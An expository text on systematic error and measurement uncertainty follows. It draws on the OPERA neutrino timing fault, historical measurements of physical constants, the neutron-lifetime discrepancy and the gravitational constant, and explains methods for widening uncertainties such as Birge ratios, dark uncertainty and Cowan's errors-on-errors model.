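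When the physicists measured the fibre again in the winter of 2011–12, the delay was about 73 ns longer because the connector at the master clock was loose. The weakened light signal took longer to trigger the electronics, so the underground clock ran late and stamped each neutrino with too early a time. The oscillator that kept time between the GPS signals also ran slightly fast, which made the neutrinos seem late and offset roughly 20 ns of the first error on average. The collaboration corrected both errors and published a new value.

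| Result | Early arrival | Statistical | Systematic | Allowance for the fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 60.7 ns | 6.9 ns | 7.4 ns | 1.0 ns |
| November 2011 | 57.8 ns | 7.8 ns | +8.3, −5.9 ns | 1.0 ns |
| Corrected, 2012 | 6.5 ns | 7.4 ns | +8.3, −8.0 ns | 3.7 ns |

The correction moved the result by 54 ns from its first value, more than seven times the systematic uncertainty quoted in September. The error in the fibre delay was about 73 times the 1.0 ns allowed for it. That allowance may well have been a fair estimate of how accurately the team had measured the delay, but neither it nor any other entry in the uncertainty budget covered the possibility that the delay would change afterwards.

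OPERA's internal checks were thorough, but they could not reveal the loose connector. The physicists compared day with night, summer with spring and autumn, and high-energy with low-energy neutrinos, and found no difference larger than about 1.1 times its uncertainty. The connector had been loose throughout the three years of data, so it affected every group equally. The analysis was also blind, which kept the physicists from choosing corrections to get the result they wanted but could not reveal a clock error.

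In October and November 2011 CERN sent much shorter proton pulses, about 3 ns long, so that each neutrino could be matched to its own pulse. Twenty neutrinos appeared to arrive 62.1 ± 3.7 ns early. This agreed with the earlier result and ruled out a fault in the method of matching pulse shapes, but the test used the same fibre and master clock, both of which were faulty. Correcting both faults changed the result for these twenty neutrinos to −1.9 ± 3.7 ns.

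Evidence from outside OPERA's own timing system supported the diagnosis. Using 306 cosmic-ray muons that had travelled horizontally through both OPERA and LVD, a neighbouring detector, the two collaborations found that OPERA's clock had shifted by 73 ± 9 ns between August 2008 and December 2011. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, found no early arrival. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) used a new run of short pulses and improved timing, and obtained 0.6 ± 0.4 (statistical) ± 3.0 (systematic) ns for the early arrival.

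### Fifteen distances to the Sun

The fault in the OPERA experiment became famous because the result would have overturned a basic principle of physics. Several researchers have examined long series of measurements of the same quantity to find out how common such errors are.

W. J. Youden, a statistical consultant at the US National Bureau of Standards, compared successive measurements of the same quantity with their stated uncertainties in the 1960s and in a 1972 article, "Enduring Values". Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, reproduces Youden's table of fifteen measurements of the astronomical unit, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, made between 1895 and 1961. Each came with the experimenter's estimate of the range of possible values. Each of the fourteen later values fell outside the range given for the one before it.

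If each range covers one standard deviation either way and successive measurements are equally good, about half of the values should fall outside the previous range by chance. But fourteen misses in a row would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such series. Comparing the ranges with the modern value, 92.956 million miles, is a more direct test, and only two of the fifteen contain it, one from 1950 and one from 1961.

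Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, explained such results by noting that an experimenter's stated error often came from a series of observations under carefully controlled conditions in one laboratory. Such a series cannot reveal a constant error.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and the decision analyst Max Henrion extended the test to other constants in an article first published in 1986 and reprinted as Henrion and Fischhoff (2002). *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* describes Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge from the motion of oil drops. Fifteen years later his value turned out to be wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

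Henrion and Fischhoff compared older measurements and officially recommended values with the best later ones, and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. The recommended values are the more serious evidence, because the committees and reviewers who choose them are supposed to allow for every source of uncertainty. In the chart for the speed of light, which a draft report by the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP, 2008) highlights, the one-standard-deviation error bar on the recommended value did not include the modern value for about 25 years. Henrion and Fischhoff compared the understated errors with the overconfidence that psychologists find when people estimate probabilities, since allowing for systematic error always involves some judgement.

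### Forty-one thousand measurements

Both studies used constants chosen partly for their interesting histories, which may exaggerate the problem. For *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from particle physics, nuclear physics, medicine and comparisons between laboratories. He included a quantity only if it had been measured at least five times with clearly stated uncertainties. He kept results that were later withdrawn or amended, since they were the best available when they appeared.

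He then took every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided their difference by their combined uncertainty:

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²)

The two laboratories in the detector example measured 400 ± 8.94 and 432 ± 2.5 Bq, so *z* is 32/9.28, or 3.4. If all uncertainties were correct and all errors followed the normal curve, fewer than one pair in a thousand would disagree by that much. This method has the advantage of not requiring the true value. Bailey weighted the pairs so that a quantity with many measurements did not dominate the results.

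| Source of measurements | *z* above 2 | *z* above 5 | *z* above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| National standards laboratories only | 23% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically none |

In particle physics, 2.4% of pairs of measurements disagreed by more than five standard deviations, about 40,000 times the share the normal curve predicts. If particle physicists understated every uncertainty by the same factor, that factor would have to be about 2.2 to explain this, and 65% of pairs would disagree by more than one standard deviation. Bailey found 41%, not far above the 32% expected. Most of the stated uncertainties must therefore be about right, while a minority are wrong by a large factor.

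The distributions resemble Student's *t*, a bell-shaped curve with much longer tails than the normal curve. In the tails, the chance of a disagreement larger than *z* falls roughly as a power of 1/*z*, with the power between about 1.6 and 3.5 in Bailey's fits. In nuclear physics, where the power is about 2, a disagreement twice as large is only about four times rarer.

Bailey considered several other explanations for the long tails, but was left with mistakes and unsuspected systematic errors. Old and careless work does not account for the tails, because leaving out results from before 2000 made little difference in most fields. A preference for publishing striking results does not account for them either, because if errors were normally distributed, researchers would have to discard millions of studies for each false five-standard-deviation result they published. Bailey suggests that researchers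 catch most large errors with consistency checks, but that some survive because researchers usually make only a few independent checks.

Some of the causes later became known. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory made an obvious blunder, reporting 139,352 ± 0.82 Bq per kilogram when the true value was about 31. A less obvious error, similar to the second laboratory's misplaced sample, affected several half-lives measured at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They disagreed with other laboratories' values for years, until staff discovered that a ring for positioning the samples had been slowly slipping for 35 years. At the Large Electron Positron collider at CERN, nobody suspected for five years that current leaking from a nearby electric railway was affecting measurements of the Z boson's mass. Often nobody finds the cause, and newer results replace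 the discordant one.

### The neutron's lifetime

In some cases, it is still unclear which measurement is wrong. A neutron outside an atomic nucleus survives for about 15 minutes on average before it decays, but two methods of measuring this lifetime give different answers.

In the bottle method, physicists confine very slow neutrons in a material or magnetic trap and count how many remain after different storage times. In the beam method, they pass neutrons through an apparatus, count the protons or electrons from their decay, and divide by the number of neutrons present. This requires absolute counts of both the neutrons and the decay products, and an accurate volume for the region where the decays occur.

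*Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) gives the current average neutron lifetime as 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds from bottle experiments and 888.45 ± 1.65 seconds from beam experiments in which physicists count protons. The averages differ by 10.15 seconds, which is six standard deviations given their combined uncertainty of 1.70 seconds. At least one of the stated uncertainties must be too small, unless the methods measure different things.

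Either method could have an unmodelled error large enough to explain the gap. The beam result would be too long if the counters missed about 1.1% of the protons. Researchers are therefore looking especially for effects that would lengthen the measured beam lifetime, and *Detection of molecular hydrogen in a neutron beam lifetime experiment* (2025) examines one possible cause, leftover gas. A proton that passes its charge to a gas molecule may go uncounted. The bottle result would be too short if neutrons disappeared from the traps in some way other than decay. To explain the whole gap, these losses alone would have to remove a neutron after 21 hours on average. Physicists correct for losses at the walls by changing the shape of the trap, which changes how often neutrons hit the walls, and extrapolating to no collisions.

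The other possibility is new physics. Bottle experiments measure every disappearance, but beam experiments count only decays that produce the expected particles. If about 1% of neutrons decayed into something else, both results could be right. According to *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (2026), one such decay, into a hydrogen atom and an antineutrino, follows from known physics but should be far too rare to explain the gap. Some theorists propose that neutrons turn into undetectable "mirror" neutrons, perhaps helped by the strong magnetic fields in the beam experiments.

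Newer evidence favours the bottle value. At the end of 2024 a group at J-PARC, an accelerator centre in Japan, released a beam result based on counting electrons. *Fundamental Nuclear and Particle Physics At Neutron Sources* (2025) gives the measured lifetime as 877.2 seconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 1.7 and a systematic uncertainty of about 4. If 1% of neutrons decayed without producing an electron, this figure should also have been close to 888. It is about two and a half standard deviations lower, which weakens the case for a hidden decay but doesn't exclude one. The lifetime calculated from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, also agrees with the bottle value. So does an estimate from the helium formed just after the Big Bang, 873.0 ± 6.3 seconds, though that estimate is too uncertain to be decisive.

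None of this identifies an error in the proton-counting experiments. Further measurements will be most useful if their likely errors differ from those of both existing methods. *A perfect crystal neutron loop cavity* (2026) proposes storing neutrons by making them circulate inside a crystal. These neutrons would have about 100,000 times the energy of those in ordinary bottles, and the main sources of systematic error would be entirely different.

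### When results agree

A disagreement of six standard deviations between two results is strong evidence that somebody has left out a source of error. Good agreement does not show that every source was included, because two results can agree when they share an error.

The speed of light is a well-documented case. Isaac, in *Escape from Zanzibar*, lists the main measurements of the 1930s and 1940s, which can now be compared with the exact value of 299,792.458 km per second:

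| Measurement | Result (km/s) | Error (km/s) | Error in stated uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | −18.5 | 3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | −21.5 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | −21.5 | 2.1 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | −16.5 | 1.2 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 ± 4 | −16.5 | 4.1 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
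| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 ± 2 | +3.5 | 1.8 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | −0.1 | less than 0.1 |

The first four results lie within 5 km per second of each other, and all are about 20 km per second too low. Looking back in 1957, Raymond Birge, the American physicist who recommended the 1942 value, counted eight results by six investigators using four completely different methods. The results agreed about twice as well as their uncertainties implied. He thought it very unlikely that so many independent systematic errors would have the same sign and nearly the same size.

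Birge's explanation was that a new precision experiment has many initial faults, and the investigator looks for them "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!" Blind analysis is meant to prevent this bias. Historians of physics call the outcome a bandwagon effect.

Birge may have helped to start this bandwagon. As early as 1934 he suggested 299,776 ± 4, based partly on preliminary data from the experiment that Albert Michelson began and Pease and Pearson finished. He also assigned that experiment its uncertainty of ±6, by separating nearly 3,000 observations into a sharp peak of good ones and a broad spread of bad ones. If he had used the standard deviation of all the observations, 13.3, the experiment's error would have been a much less surprising 1.4 standard deviations.

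Engineers were among the first to notice the problem. During the Second World War, the British guided bombers with a radar system called Oboe, which converted the travel time of radio signals into distances. Its engineers found systematic discrepancies when they used the official speed of light, and these mostly vanished when they used 299,787.6 km/s instead. Carl Aslakson found the same discrepancy when he compared distances from an American radar system with those from ground surveys. He checked his equipment and calculations for faults before working out which speed of light would make the distances agree.

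Youden's table contains another example. In 1958 and 1959, groups at Millstone Hill in the United States and Jodrell Bank in England derived the astronomical unit from radar signals that they believed had bounced off Venus. Their values, 92.874 and 92.876 million miles, agreed closely, but both were about 80,000 miles too low. The American group had stated a range of only ±1,000 miles. The echoes were probably noise, and the second group knew what the first had found.

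New results can also stop agreeing with earlier ones without anyone learning why. Henrion and Fischhoff mention six measurements, made before 1973, of a number that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. The six agreed reasonably well, but later and more accurate measurements consistently differed from their average by about seven standard deviations.

Bailey looked for the bandwagon effect in his whole collection. In physics, two measurements were more likely to agree if they were published close together in time, but there was no such pattern in medicine. As he points out, the pattern does not show whether physicists steered towards expected values or merely used the same methods at the same time. In the comparisons between laboratories, participants did not know the right answer or each other's results, and their results disagreed more than those in any of the published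 fields. One would expect this if knowledge of earlier results suppresses disagreement elsewhere, though these comparisons also included some less experienced laboratories and different kinds of measurement.

For these reasons Bailey regards his figures as lower limits on how often large errors occur. The figures also omit errors that researchers find before formal publication. OPERA's first result, for example, appeared only as a preprint, and the journal version gave the corrected value.

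The closest agreement in his data came from six leading national laboratories measuring physical standards such as length and mass. Even so, about 0.1% of their results should disagree by more than five standard deviations, a thousand times more than the normal curve predicts. These laboratories regularly compare their methods, which removes many differences between them but not an error in a method they share. When physicists developed a way to define the kilogram by counting the atoms in a silicon crystal, they found inconsistencies with earlier results from the established method, an electromagnetic balance.

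## Widening the stated uncertainty for errors left out

When several results for the same quantity disagree, the size of their disagreement gives a rough idea of how much unidentified error the stated uncertainties leave out. Suppose three laboratories measure one radioactive sample, each with its own detector, calibration and reference source, and report 416 ± 4, 400 ± 8 and 384 ± 8 Bq. The highest and lowest results differ by 32 Bq, which is 3.6 times their combined uncertainty. Someone combining the results into a single value can widen its uncertainty in several ways, depending on which stated uncertainties they think are too small.

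### Chi-squared and the Birge ratio

Weighting the results by one over their variances, in the ratio 4:1:1, gives an average of 408 Bq with an uncertainty of 3.3 Bq. Chi-squared adds up the squared distances from this average, each in units of the laboratory's own uncertainty:

χ² = (8/4)² + (8/8)² + (24/8)² = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14

For *N* independent results with correct uncertainties and normally distributed errors, chi-squared averages *N* − 1. For three such results, the average is 2, and a value of 14 or more would occur about once in 1,100 cases.

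The Birge ratio compares the observed chi-squared with its expected value:

*R* = √(χ² / (*N* − 1)) = √7 = 2.65

The Birge ratio is named after Raymond Birge, whose recommended value for the speed of light turned out to be too low. Multiplying all three stated uncertainties by 2.65 reduces chi-squared to 2. The average stays at 408 Bq because the weights keep the same proportions, but its uncertainty grows to 8.6 Bq.

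The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration that compiles and averages measurements in particle physics, multiplies the uncertainty of an average by a scale factor equal to the Birge ratio or 1, whichever is larger. Results that agree unusually well therefore never shrink the uncertainty. Mishima and Oda (2025), in *Implementing Errors on Errors*, describe the method as practical but lacking a clear theoretical foundation.

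Both procedures treat every laboratory as having understated its uncertainty by the same factor. Bailey's 41,000 measurements suggest this is often false, since most of the stated uncertainties seemed about right and a minority were badly wrong. The factor is also a poor estimate when there are few results. If all three laboratories had stated their uncertainties correctly, the scale factor would still exceed 1 in 37% of cases. If all three had stated half the correct figure, it would equal 1, and correct nothing, in 22% of cases.

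Scaling can also make the result depend on the order in which measurements are averaged. Averaging the two less precise results first and applying the scale factor gives 392 ± 8 Bq. Averaging this with 416 ± 4 Bq and scaling again gives 411 ± 9.6 Bq instead of 408 ± 8.6 Bq. Without scaling, every order gives 408 Bq. Mishima and Oda mention this bias, which the physicist Giulio D'Agostini has analysed.

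### Dark uncertainty

The other common method adds the same variance to every result instead of multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor. The analytical chemists Michael Thompson and Stephen Ellison named this extra component dark uncertainty. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) explains that they chose the name because the component becomes visible only when someone compares independent results.

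In the simplest model, each laboratory's result contains the error it allowed for and a further error it did not allow for. The further errors differ between laboratories and come from a distribution with a mean of zero and an unknown standard deviation τ. For the three laboratories, the expected value of chi-squared is then 2 + 0.0469τ², where the coefficient depends only on the stated uncertainties. Setting this equal to the observed 14 gives τ² = 256, or a dark uncertainty of 16 Bq. The statisticians Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird developed this way of estimating τ, which is widely used in medical research to combine the results of clinical trials.

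Adding 256 to each variance gives 272, 320 and 320. The weights are now nearly equal, so the average moves from 408 to 401 Bq and its uncertainty is 10 Bq. The most precise laboratory loses much of its influence because the 4 Bq uncertainty it claimed is small compared with an extra error of 16 Bq.

The difference matters most when a result with a small uncertainty is wrong. In the detector example, the true activity was 400 Bq. One laboratory reported 400 ± 8.94 Bq, and the one with the misplaced sample reported 432 ± 2.5 Bq. The scale factor gives an average of 430 ± 8.3 Bq, which is wrong by 3.6 times its widened uncertainty. Dark uncertainty gives 417 ± 16 Bq, which is wrong by about its own uncertainty. If the less precise laboratory had made the mistake instead, the scale factor would have given the more accurate average. Nobody can tell which method to prefer from two results without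 knowing which laboratory is wrong.

### The gravitational constant

The gravitational constant, *G*, sets the strength of the attraction between two masses. It is hard to measure because gravity between laboratory-sized objects is extremely weak. *Space-Based Lock-In Determination* notes that *G* has the largest relative uncertainty of any constant in the tables of CODATA, the international committee that publishes recommended values.

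In the latest adjustment, Mohr, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, used the same 16 measurements as in the previous one and kept the recommended value of *G*, 6.67430 ± 0.00015. (All values of *G* here are in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².) That uncertainty includes an expansion factor of 3.9, without which it would be about 0.00004. *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (2026) gives smaller factors for other data in the same adjustment, 1.7 for precise frequencies in simple atoms and 2.5 for data on the fine-structure constant.

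CODATA chooses its factor of 3.9 so that every result lies within two expanded uncertainties of the recommended value. The most discrepant result was therefore nearly eight of its own stated uncertainties away. Because the factor depends on that single result, it differs from the Birge ratio, which Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculates as 3.61 from all sixteen results. An earlier review, *Measurements of the Newtonian Constant of Gravitation, G* (Rothleitner and Schlamminger, 2017), put the Birge ratio at about five for the measurements then available.

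Kumar also tested whether multiplying the uncertainties describes the scatter of the 16 results better than adding a fixed amount to them, as dark uncertainty does. Multiplying did better, by odds of about six to one on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. With only 16 results, this is weak evidence, and Kumar does not conclude that the laboratories' hidden errors grow in proportion to their stated uncertainties.

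Merkatas and colleagues allow groups of experiments to have different amounts, or "shades", of dark uncertainty. Rinaldi, Middleton and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian analysis of systematic errors*, object that this model adds statistical uncertainty and leaves out systematic errors. They find the grouping sensible only for experiments with something in common, such as a method or a team. The first objection is weaker when each experiment supplies a single value, because a constant offset then affects that value in the same way as one draw of an extra random error. The model's assumption that the hidden errors average to zero is a more serious weakness.

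In April 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a measurement of the gravitational constant made with a torsion balance from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France. The balance's masses hang from a thin metal strip, which twists when heavier masses nearby attract them. At BIPM the balance had given (6.67554 ± 0.00016) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². The physicist Stephan Schlamminger kept the analysis blind until 2024 by having a colleague subtract a secret number from the weights of some of the masses.

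The institute's announcement, *NIST Weighs In on the Mystery of the Gravitational Constant* (2026), gives the result as 6.67387. The abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026), in the institute's publications database, gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020. Each figure is below the French one by roughly seven times the combined uncertainty of the two experiments. An error that came unchanged with the balance from France would have shifted both teams' results equally, so at least one team missed an error that the other did not share.

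The NIST measurements also disagree with each other. The team used copper masses and then sapphire ones, and took measurements with each kind in two ways. In free mode, they let the strip twist and measured the angle. In servo mode, they used a voltage to hold the strip still and calculated the force from the voltage.

| Masses | Free mode | Servo mode |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 6.674021 | 6.673642 |
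| Sapphire | 6.673636 | 6.672637 |

NIST's announcement describes the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical, but Kumar finds a Birge ratio of 2.89 for the four NIST values after allowing for their correlations. Whether the new result is surprising, given the older ones, depends on how one treats this scatter. If the NIST uncertainties are correct as stated, the four values have a probability of about 2 in 10 million. If the uncertainties are too small by the same factor as the historical ones, the probability is 0.38, which is unremarkable. Kumar estimates that factor as 2.97 after leaving out the BIPM result.

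A pattern in the scatter may explain it, which widening the uncertainty does not do. In all four comparisons that Kumar examined, three with copper and one with sapphire, the free mode gave the larger twisting force, and the differences fit a constant extra force better than a percentage error. A constant extra force would matter more for sapphire, which is less dense and so produces a weaker pull. Experimenters could test this by changing the distance between the masses, because a constant error would be a smaller fraction of the total when the pull was stronger. If they found the cause, they could correct for it instead of enlarging the uncertainty.

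### Errors on errors

The scale factor and dark uncertainty adjust the uncertainties only after the results disagree. Glen Cowan, a particle physicist, observes that the size of a systematic error is often itself a rough estimate. In *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (2018), he notes that when physicists estimate the effect of terms missing from a theoretical calculation, figures that differ by 50% or even a factor of two may both be reasonable. He includes this uncertainty about the size of the error in the likelihood, which already contains a nuisance parameter for each systematic error.

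Let θ be a possible offset in a result, for which the best estimate is zero, and let *s* be its stated standard deviation. In an ordinary fit, an offset of θ adds a penalty of

θ² / *s*²

to the quantity that the fit minimises. Cowan treats *s*² as an estimate of an unknown true variance σ². He assumes that such estimates follow a gamma distribution, and the analyst chooses its width through a number *r*, roughly the relative uncertainty of *s*. An *r* of 0.5 means that the stated size of the error is itself uncertain by about 50%. For each possible offset, the fit then selects the true variance that best suits both the offset and the stated value:

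σ² = (*s*² + 2*r*²θ²) / (1 + 2*r*²)

A large offset therefore raises the fitted variance. With *r* = 0.5, an offset of five times *s* triples the fitted standard deviation. Substituting this variance into the likelihood replaces the quadratic penalty with a logarithmic one:

(1 + 1/(2*r*²)) × ln(1 + 2*r*²θ²/*s*²)

When *r* is very small, this reduces to the ordinary penalty. For larger *r*, the two differ little for small offsets and greatly for large ones:

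| Offset | Ordinary penalty | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × *s* | 1 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 2 × *s* | 4 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 × *s* | 25 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| 10 × *s* | 100 | 29.7 | 11.8 |

The logarithmic penalty is equivalent to replacing the normal distribution for the offset with Student's *t*, the long-tailed curve that resembles the distribution of disagreements in Bailey's collection. Choosing *r* = 0.5 means trusting *s* as much as a standard deviation calculated from three readings, and choosing *r* = 0.2 means trusting it as much as one calculated from 13 or 14 readings.

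Cowan illustrates the effect with five measurements, each with a statistical and a systematic uncertainty of 1. When all five are close to 10, the average is 10.00 ± 0.63. If one of them moves to 20, the ordinary average becomes 12.00 with the same ± 0.63, even though the results now conflict. With *r* = 0.2, the average is 10.75 ± 0.78, so the outlier shifts it less and the interval widens. Enlarging each systematic uncertainty by 20% instead leaves the average at 12.00 and gives an uncertainty of 0.70 whether or not the results agree.

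The three laboratories' results from the start of the section show how much the choice of method can matter. The last row treats the whole of each stated uncertainty as uncertain by 50%:

| Treatment | Combined activity |
|---|---|
| Stated uncertainties | 408 ± 3.3 Bq |
| Birge ratio or scale factor | 408 ± 8.6 Bq |
| Dark uncertainty | 401 ± 10 Bq |
| Errors on errors, *r* = 0.5 | 413 Bq, with an interval from 396 to 417 |

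Dark uncertainty moves the average towards the middle of the three results, while Cowan's model moves it towards the most precise one. A logarithmic penalty penalizes one large misfit relatively lightly, so the fit stays close to 416 and 384 becomes the outlier. The asymmetric interval still includes 400.

The interval comes from a standard approximation, which becomes less reliable as *r* grows. In Cowan's simulations with two measurements, nominal 68.3% intervals from this approximation contained the true value 63.1% of the time at *r* = 0.5 and 56.4% at *r* = 1. A more elaborate method gave 66.7% and 61.7%. When results agree better than expected, the model can make the interval slightly narrower.

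The analyst has to choose *r*, normally by asking the people who estimated the systematic errors how good their estimates are. Physicists often estimate such an error from the difference between two methods. This amounts to a standard deviation from two readings, so *r* is 0.71. Cowan warns against adopting the model only after the results disagree, because *r* should describe how well people knew the errors beforehand.

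D'Agostini had proposed a Bayesian version in 1999, in which the ratio between each experiment's true standard deviation and its stated one has a probability distribution. One over the square of this ratio follows a gamma distribution with two adjustable parameters, *k* and λ. D'Agostini recommended values of about 1.3 and 0.6, which give the ratio a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With these values, the stated uncertainties are right on average, but any one of them may be far off.

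Mishima and Oda showed that the two models match parameter by parameter. Cowan imagines the estimate of the variance varying around a fixed true value, while D'Agostini holds the estimate fixed and assigns probabilities to the true value, but in both the ratio of the two follows a gamma distribution. Setting

*k* = λ = 1/(4*r*²)

makes the distributions identical. D'Agostini's recommended pair does not satisfy this condition, and Mishima and Oda suggest using equal values, such as *k* = λ = 1, which corresponds to *r* = 0.5.

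Even with matching parameters, the two approaches can report different numbers, because a frequentist usually quotes the peak of the likelihood and a Bayesian often quotes an average. For the three laboratories, with a flat prior for the activity, the same curve peaks at 413 Bq but has a mean of 405 Bq and a standard deviation of 9 Bq. The gap between peak and mean is large here because the curve is lopsided.

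### The mass of the top quark

*Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations* (Canonero and Cowan, 2024) applies the model to 15 measurements of the top quark's mass from ATLAS and CMS. The ordinary method gives an average of 172.51 ± 0.33 GeV.

They then treated the size of each of the eight largest systematic uncertainties as uncertain in turn, over a range of values of *r*. The average never moved by more than 0.1 GeV. The interval stayed almost the same for every source except the largest, which concerns how the detectors respond to the sprays of particles that bottom quarks produce. If physicists knew the size of that uncertainty only to about 50%, the interval would grow by about 6%. Canonero and Cowan conclude that the combination is robust.

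That conclusion depends on the agreement among the 15 results. To see the effect of a conflicting result, they added an invented measurement of 174.5 GeV, in two versions.

| Invented measurement | Ordinary average | Largest growth of the interval with errors on errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 172.51 ± 0.33 GeV | 6% |
| 174.5 ± 0.4 (statistical) ± 0.5 (systematic) GeV | 172.91 ± 0.29 GeV | 25% |
| 174.5 ± 0.2 (statistical) ± 0.25 (systematic) GeV | 173.50 ± 0.23 GeV | 70% |

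In the ordinary average, the more precise outlier makes the uncertainty smaller, even though it conflicts with the original average by more than four standard deviations. When Canonero and Cowan treated the size of the outlier's systematic error as uncertain, the average moved back towards 172.51 GeV and the interval widened. They did not estimate how uncertain the real systematic errors are, so their figures show how sensitive the combination is but do not replace the published uncertainty.

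### Shared errors and single results

All these methods depend on disagreement among results, so they cannot reveal an error common to every result. For example, the weighted average of the four measurements of the speed of light from 1935 to 1941 is 299,773.3 ± 4.6 km per second, which is too low by more than four times its uncertainty. But chi-squared is only 0.13, when 3 would be expected. The Birge ratio is 0.21, so the scale factor is 1, and the estimated dark uncertainty is zero. Multiplying the uncertainty by the Birge ratio itself would have shrunk it to 1 km per second.

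*Titanic overconfidence* (2026), which examines how semiconductor manufacturers combine measurements from different instruments, therefore treats an estimate of dark uncertainty as a lower bound. Cowan's model has the same limitation. It reduces the influence of an outlier when each measurement has its own offset. But if all the measurements share one offset, they can agree perfectly however large it is, and the fit leaves its estimate of the offset at zero.

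A single experiment gives no scatter between laboratories, so the Birge ratio becomes zero divided by zero and nobody can estimate a dark uncertainty. Cowan's model still gives an answer, but it depends on the analyst's guess at *r*. For example, OPERA's first result for how early its neutrinos arrived is 6.0 standard deviations from zero if the stated systematic uncertainty is exactly right. By the same approximation as before, that distance falls to 4.8 with *r* = 0.2 and to 3.2 with *r* = 0.5. Nobody could tell from that experiment's data alone which value of *r* to use.

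## Where the line between the two kinds blurs

Analysts who estimate dark uncertainty treat each laboratory's constant error as a random draw from a population of laboratories. An error can also switch between the two kinds within a single laboratory if the staff change how they repeat the measurement.

### One calibration or a hundred

The error in the detector's efficiency began as a chance fluctuation in the calibration count and became constant because the staff used the same calibration for every run. After 100 runs, the measured activity is 400 ± 8.01 Bq.

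If the staff recalibrate before every run, using the same detector, reference source and sample, the individual results scatter more, but the uncertainty of their average falls to 0.89 Bq.

Part of this improvement comes from extra data, since 100 calibrations collect 250,000 counts instead of 2,500. We can separate the effect of the extra data from that of the change of routine by supposing that the staff do all 100 calibrations first, combine them into one efficiency with an uncertainty of 0.2%, and use that figure for all 100 runs.

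| Routine | Scatter of the runs | Error common to all runs | Uncertainty of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration, then 100 runs | 4 Bq | 8 Bq | 8.01 Bq |
| 100 calibrations, then 100 runs | 4 Bq | 0.8 Bq | 0.89 Bq |
| A new calibration before each run | 8.94 Bq | none | 0.89 Bq |

The last two routines collect the same amount of data and reach the same uncertainty. Doing the calibrations first leaves a systematic error of about 0.8 Bq that cannot be detected from the runs. Alternating calibrations and runs makes the calibration errors random, so the staff can get the whole uncertainty by dividing the observed scatter by ten. If a technician also puts the reference source in a slightly different place each time, the scatter will include that error too, even if nobody has thought of it. An error in the reference source's certificate would stay constant under all three routines.

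NIST's *Classification of Components of Uncertainty* states that whether a component is random or systematic depends on how the quantity enters the model of the measurement, so a random component can become systematic, or the reverse, when someone uses the quantity differently. For example, a hospital might buy the laboratory's sample as a reference source, certified at 400 ± 8.94 Bq. That uncertainty combines 4 Bq that the laboratory regarded as random with 8 Bq that it regarded as systematic. For the hospital, both are part of one constant error in everything it measures with the source. If it bought ten sources from ten laboratories with independent calibrations, the errors would differ, and their average would typically be only 2.8 Bq.

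### Making a constant error random

Experimenters sometimes convert constant errors into random ones on purpose. Suppose a technician is measuring the difference in mass between two metal weights, A and B, on a balance whose readings creep up by 0.3 mg between the first and second weighing of each pair. If the technician always weighs A first, B will seem 0.3 mg too heavy in every pair. If a coin toss decides the order each time, the creep raises the apparent difference in about half of the pairs and lowers it in the others. After 25 pairs, the average is typically wrong by 0.3/√25, or 0.06 mg. The statistician Ronald Fisher made this kind of randomisation a standard part of experimental design in the 1920s and 1930s.

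The coin toss doesn't change how the balance behaves. The probabilities come from the coin, so the technician doesn't have to understand the drift or even suspect that it exists. Weighing in a fixed symmetrical order, as in the thermometer calibrations that Eisenhart described, would cancel a steady drift, but it could fail if the drift followed a pattern similar to the weighing order.

Whether the error is random also depends on how the analyst uses the records. If the technician noted which weight came first, an analyst could compare the pairs that began with A with those that began with B, estimate the creep at about 0.3 mg and subtract it. An analyst who ignored the notes would see the creep as random scatter.

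Changing instruments works in a similar way. If the laboratory divides its 100 runs equally between four detectors and calibrates each separately, the four independent efficiency errors partly cancel, and the uncertainty of the average falls from 8.01 to 4.02 Bq. If all four calibrations use the same reference source, an error in the source's certificate does not cancel.

### Drift and 1/f noise

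Some errors stay constant over a few minutes but vary over a few days. A drift in the detector's electronics barely changes during one 100-second run, so all the readings in that run share it, but it differs from one week to the next. Such a drift fits neither term in the formula for the variance of a mean, one of which shrinks with repetition while the other stays the same.

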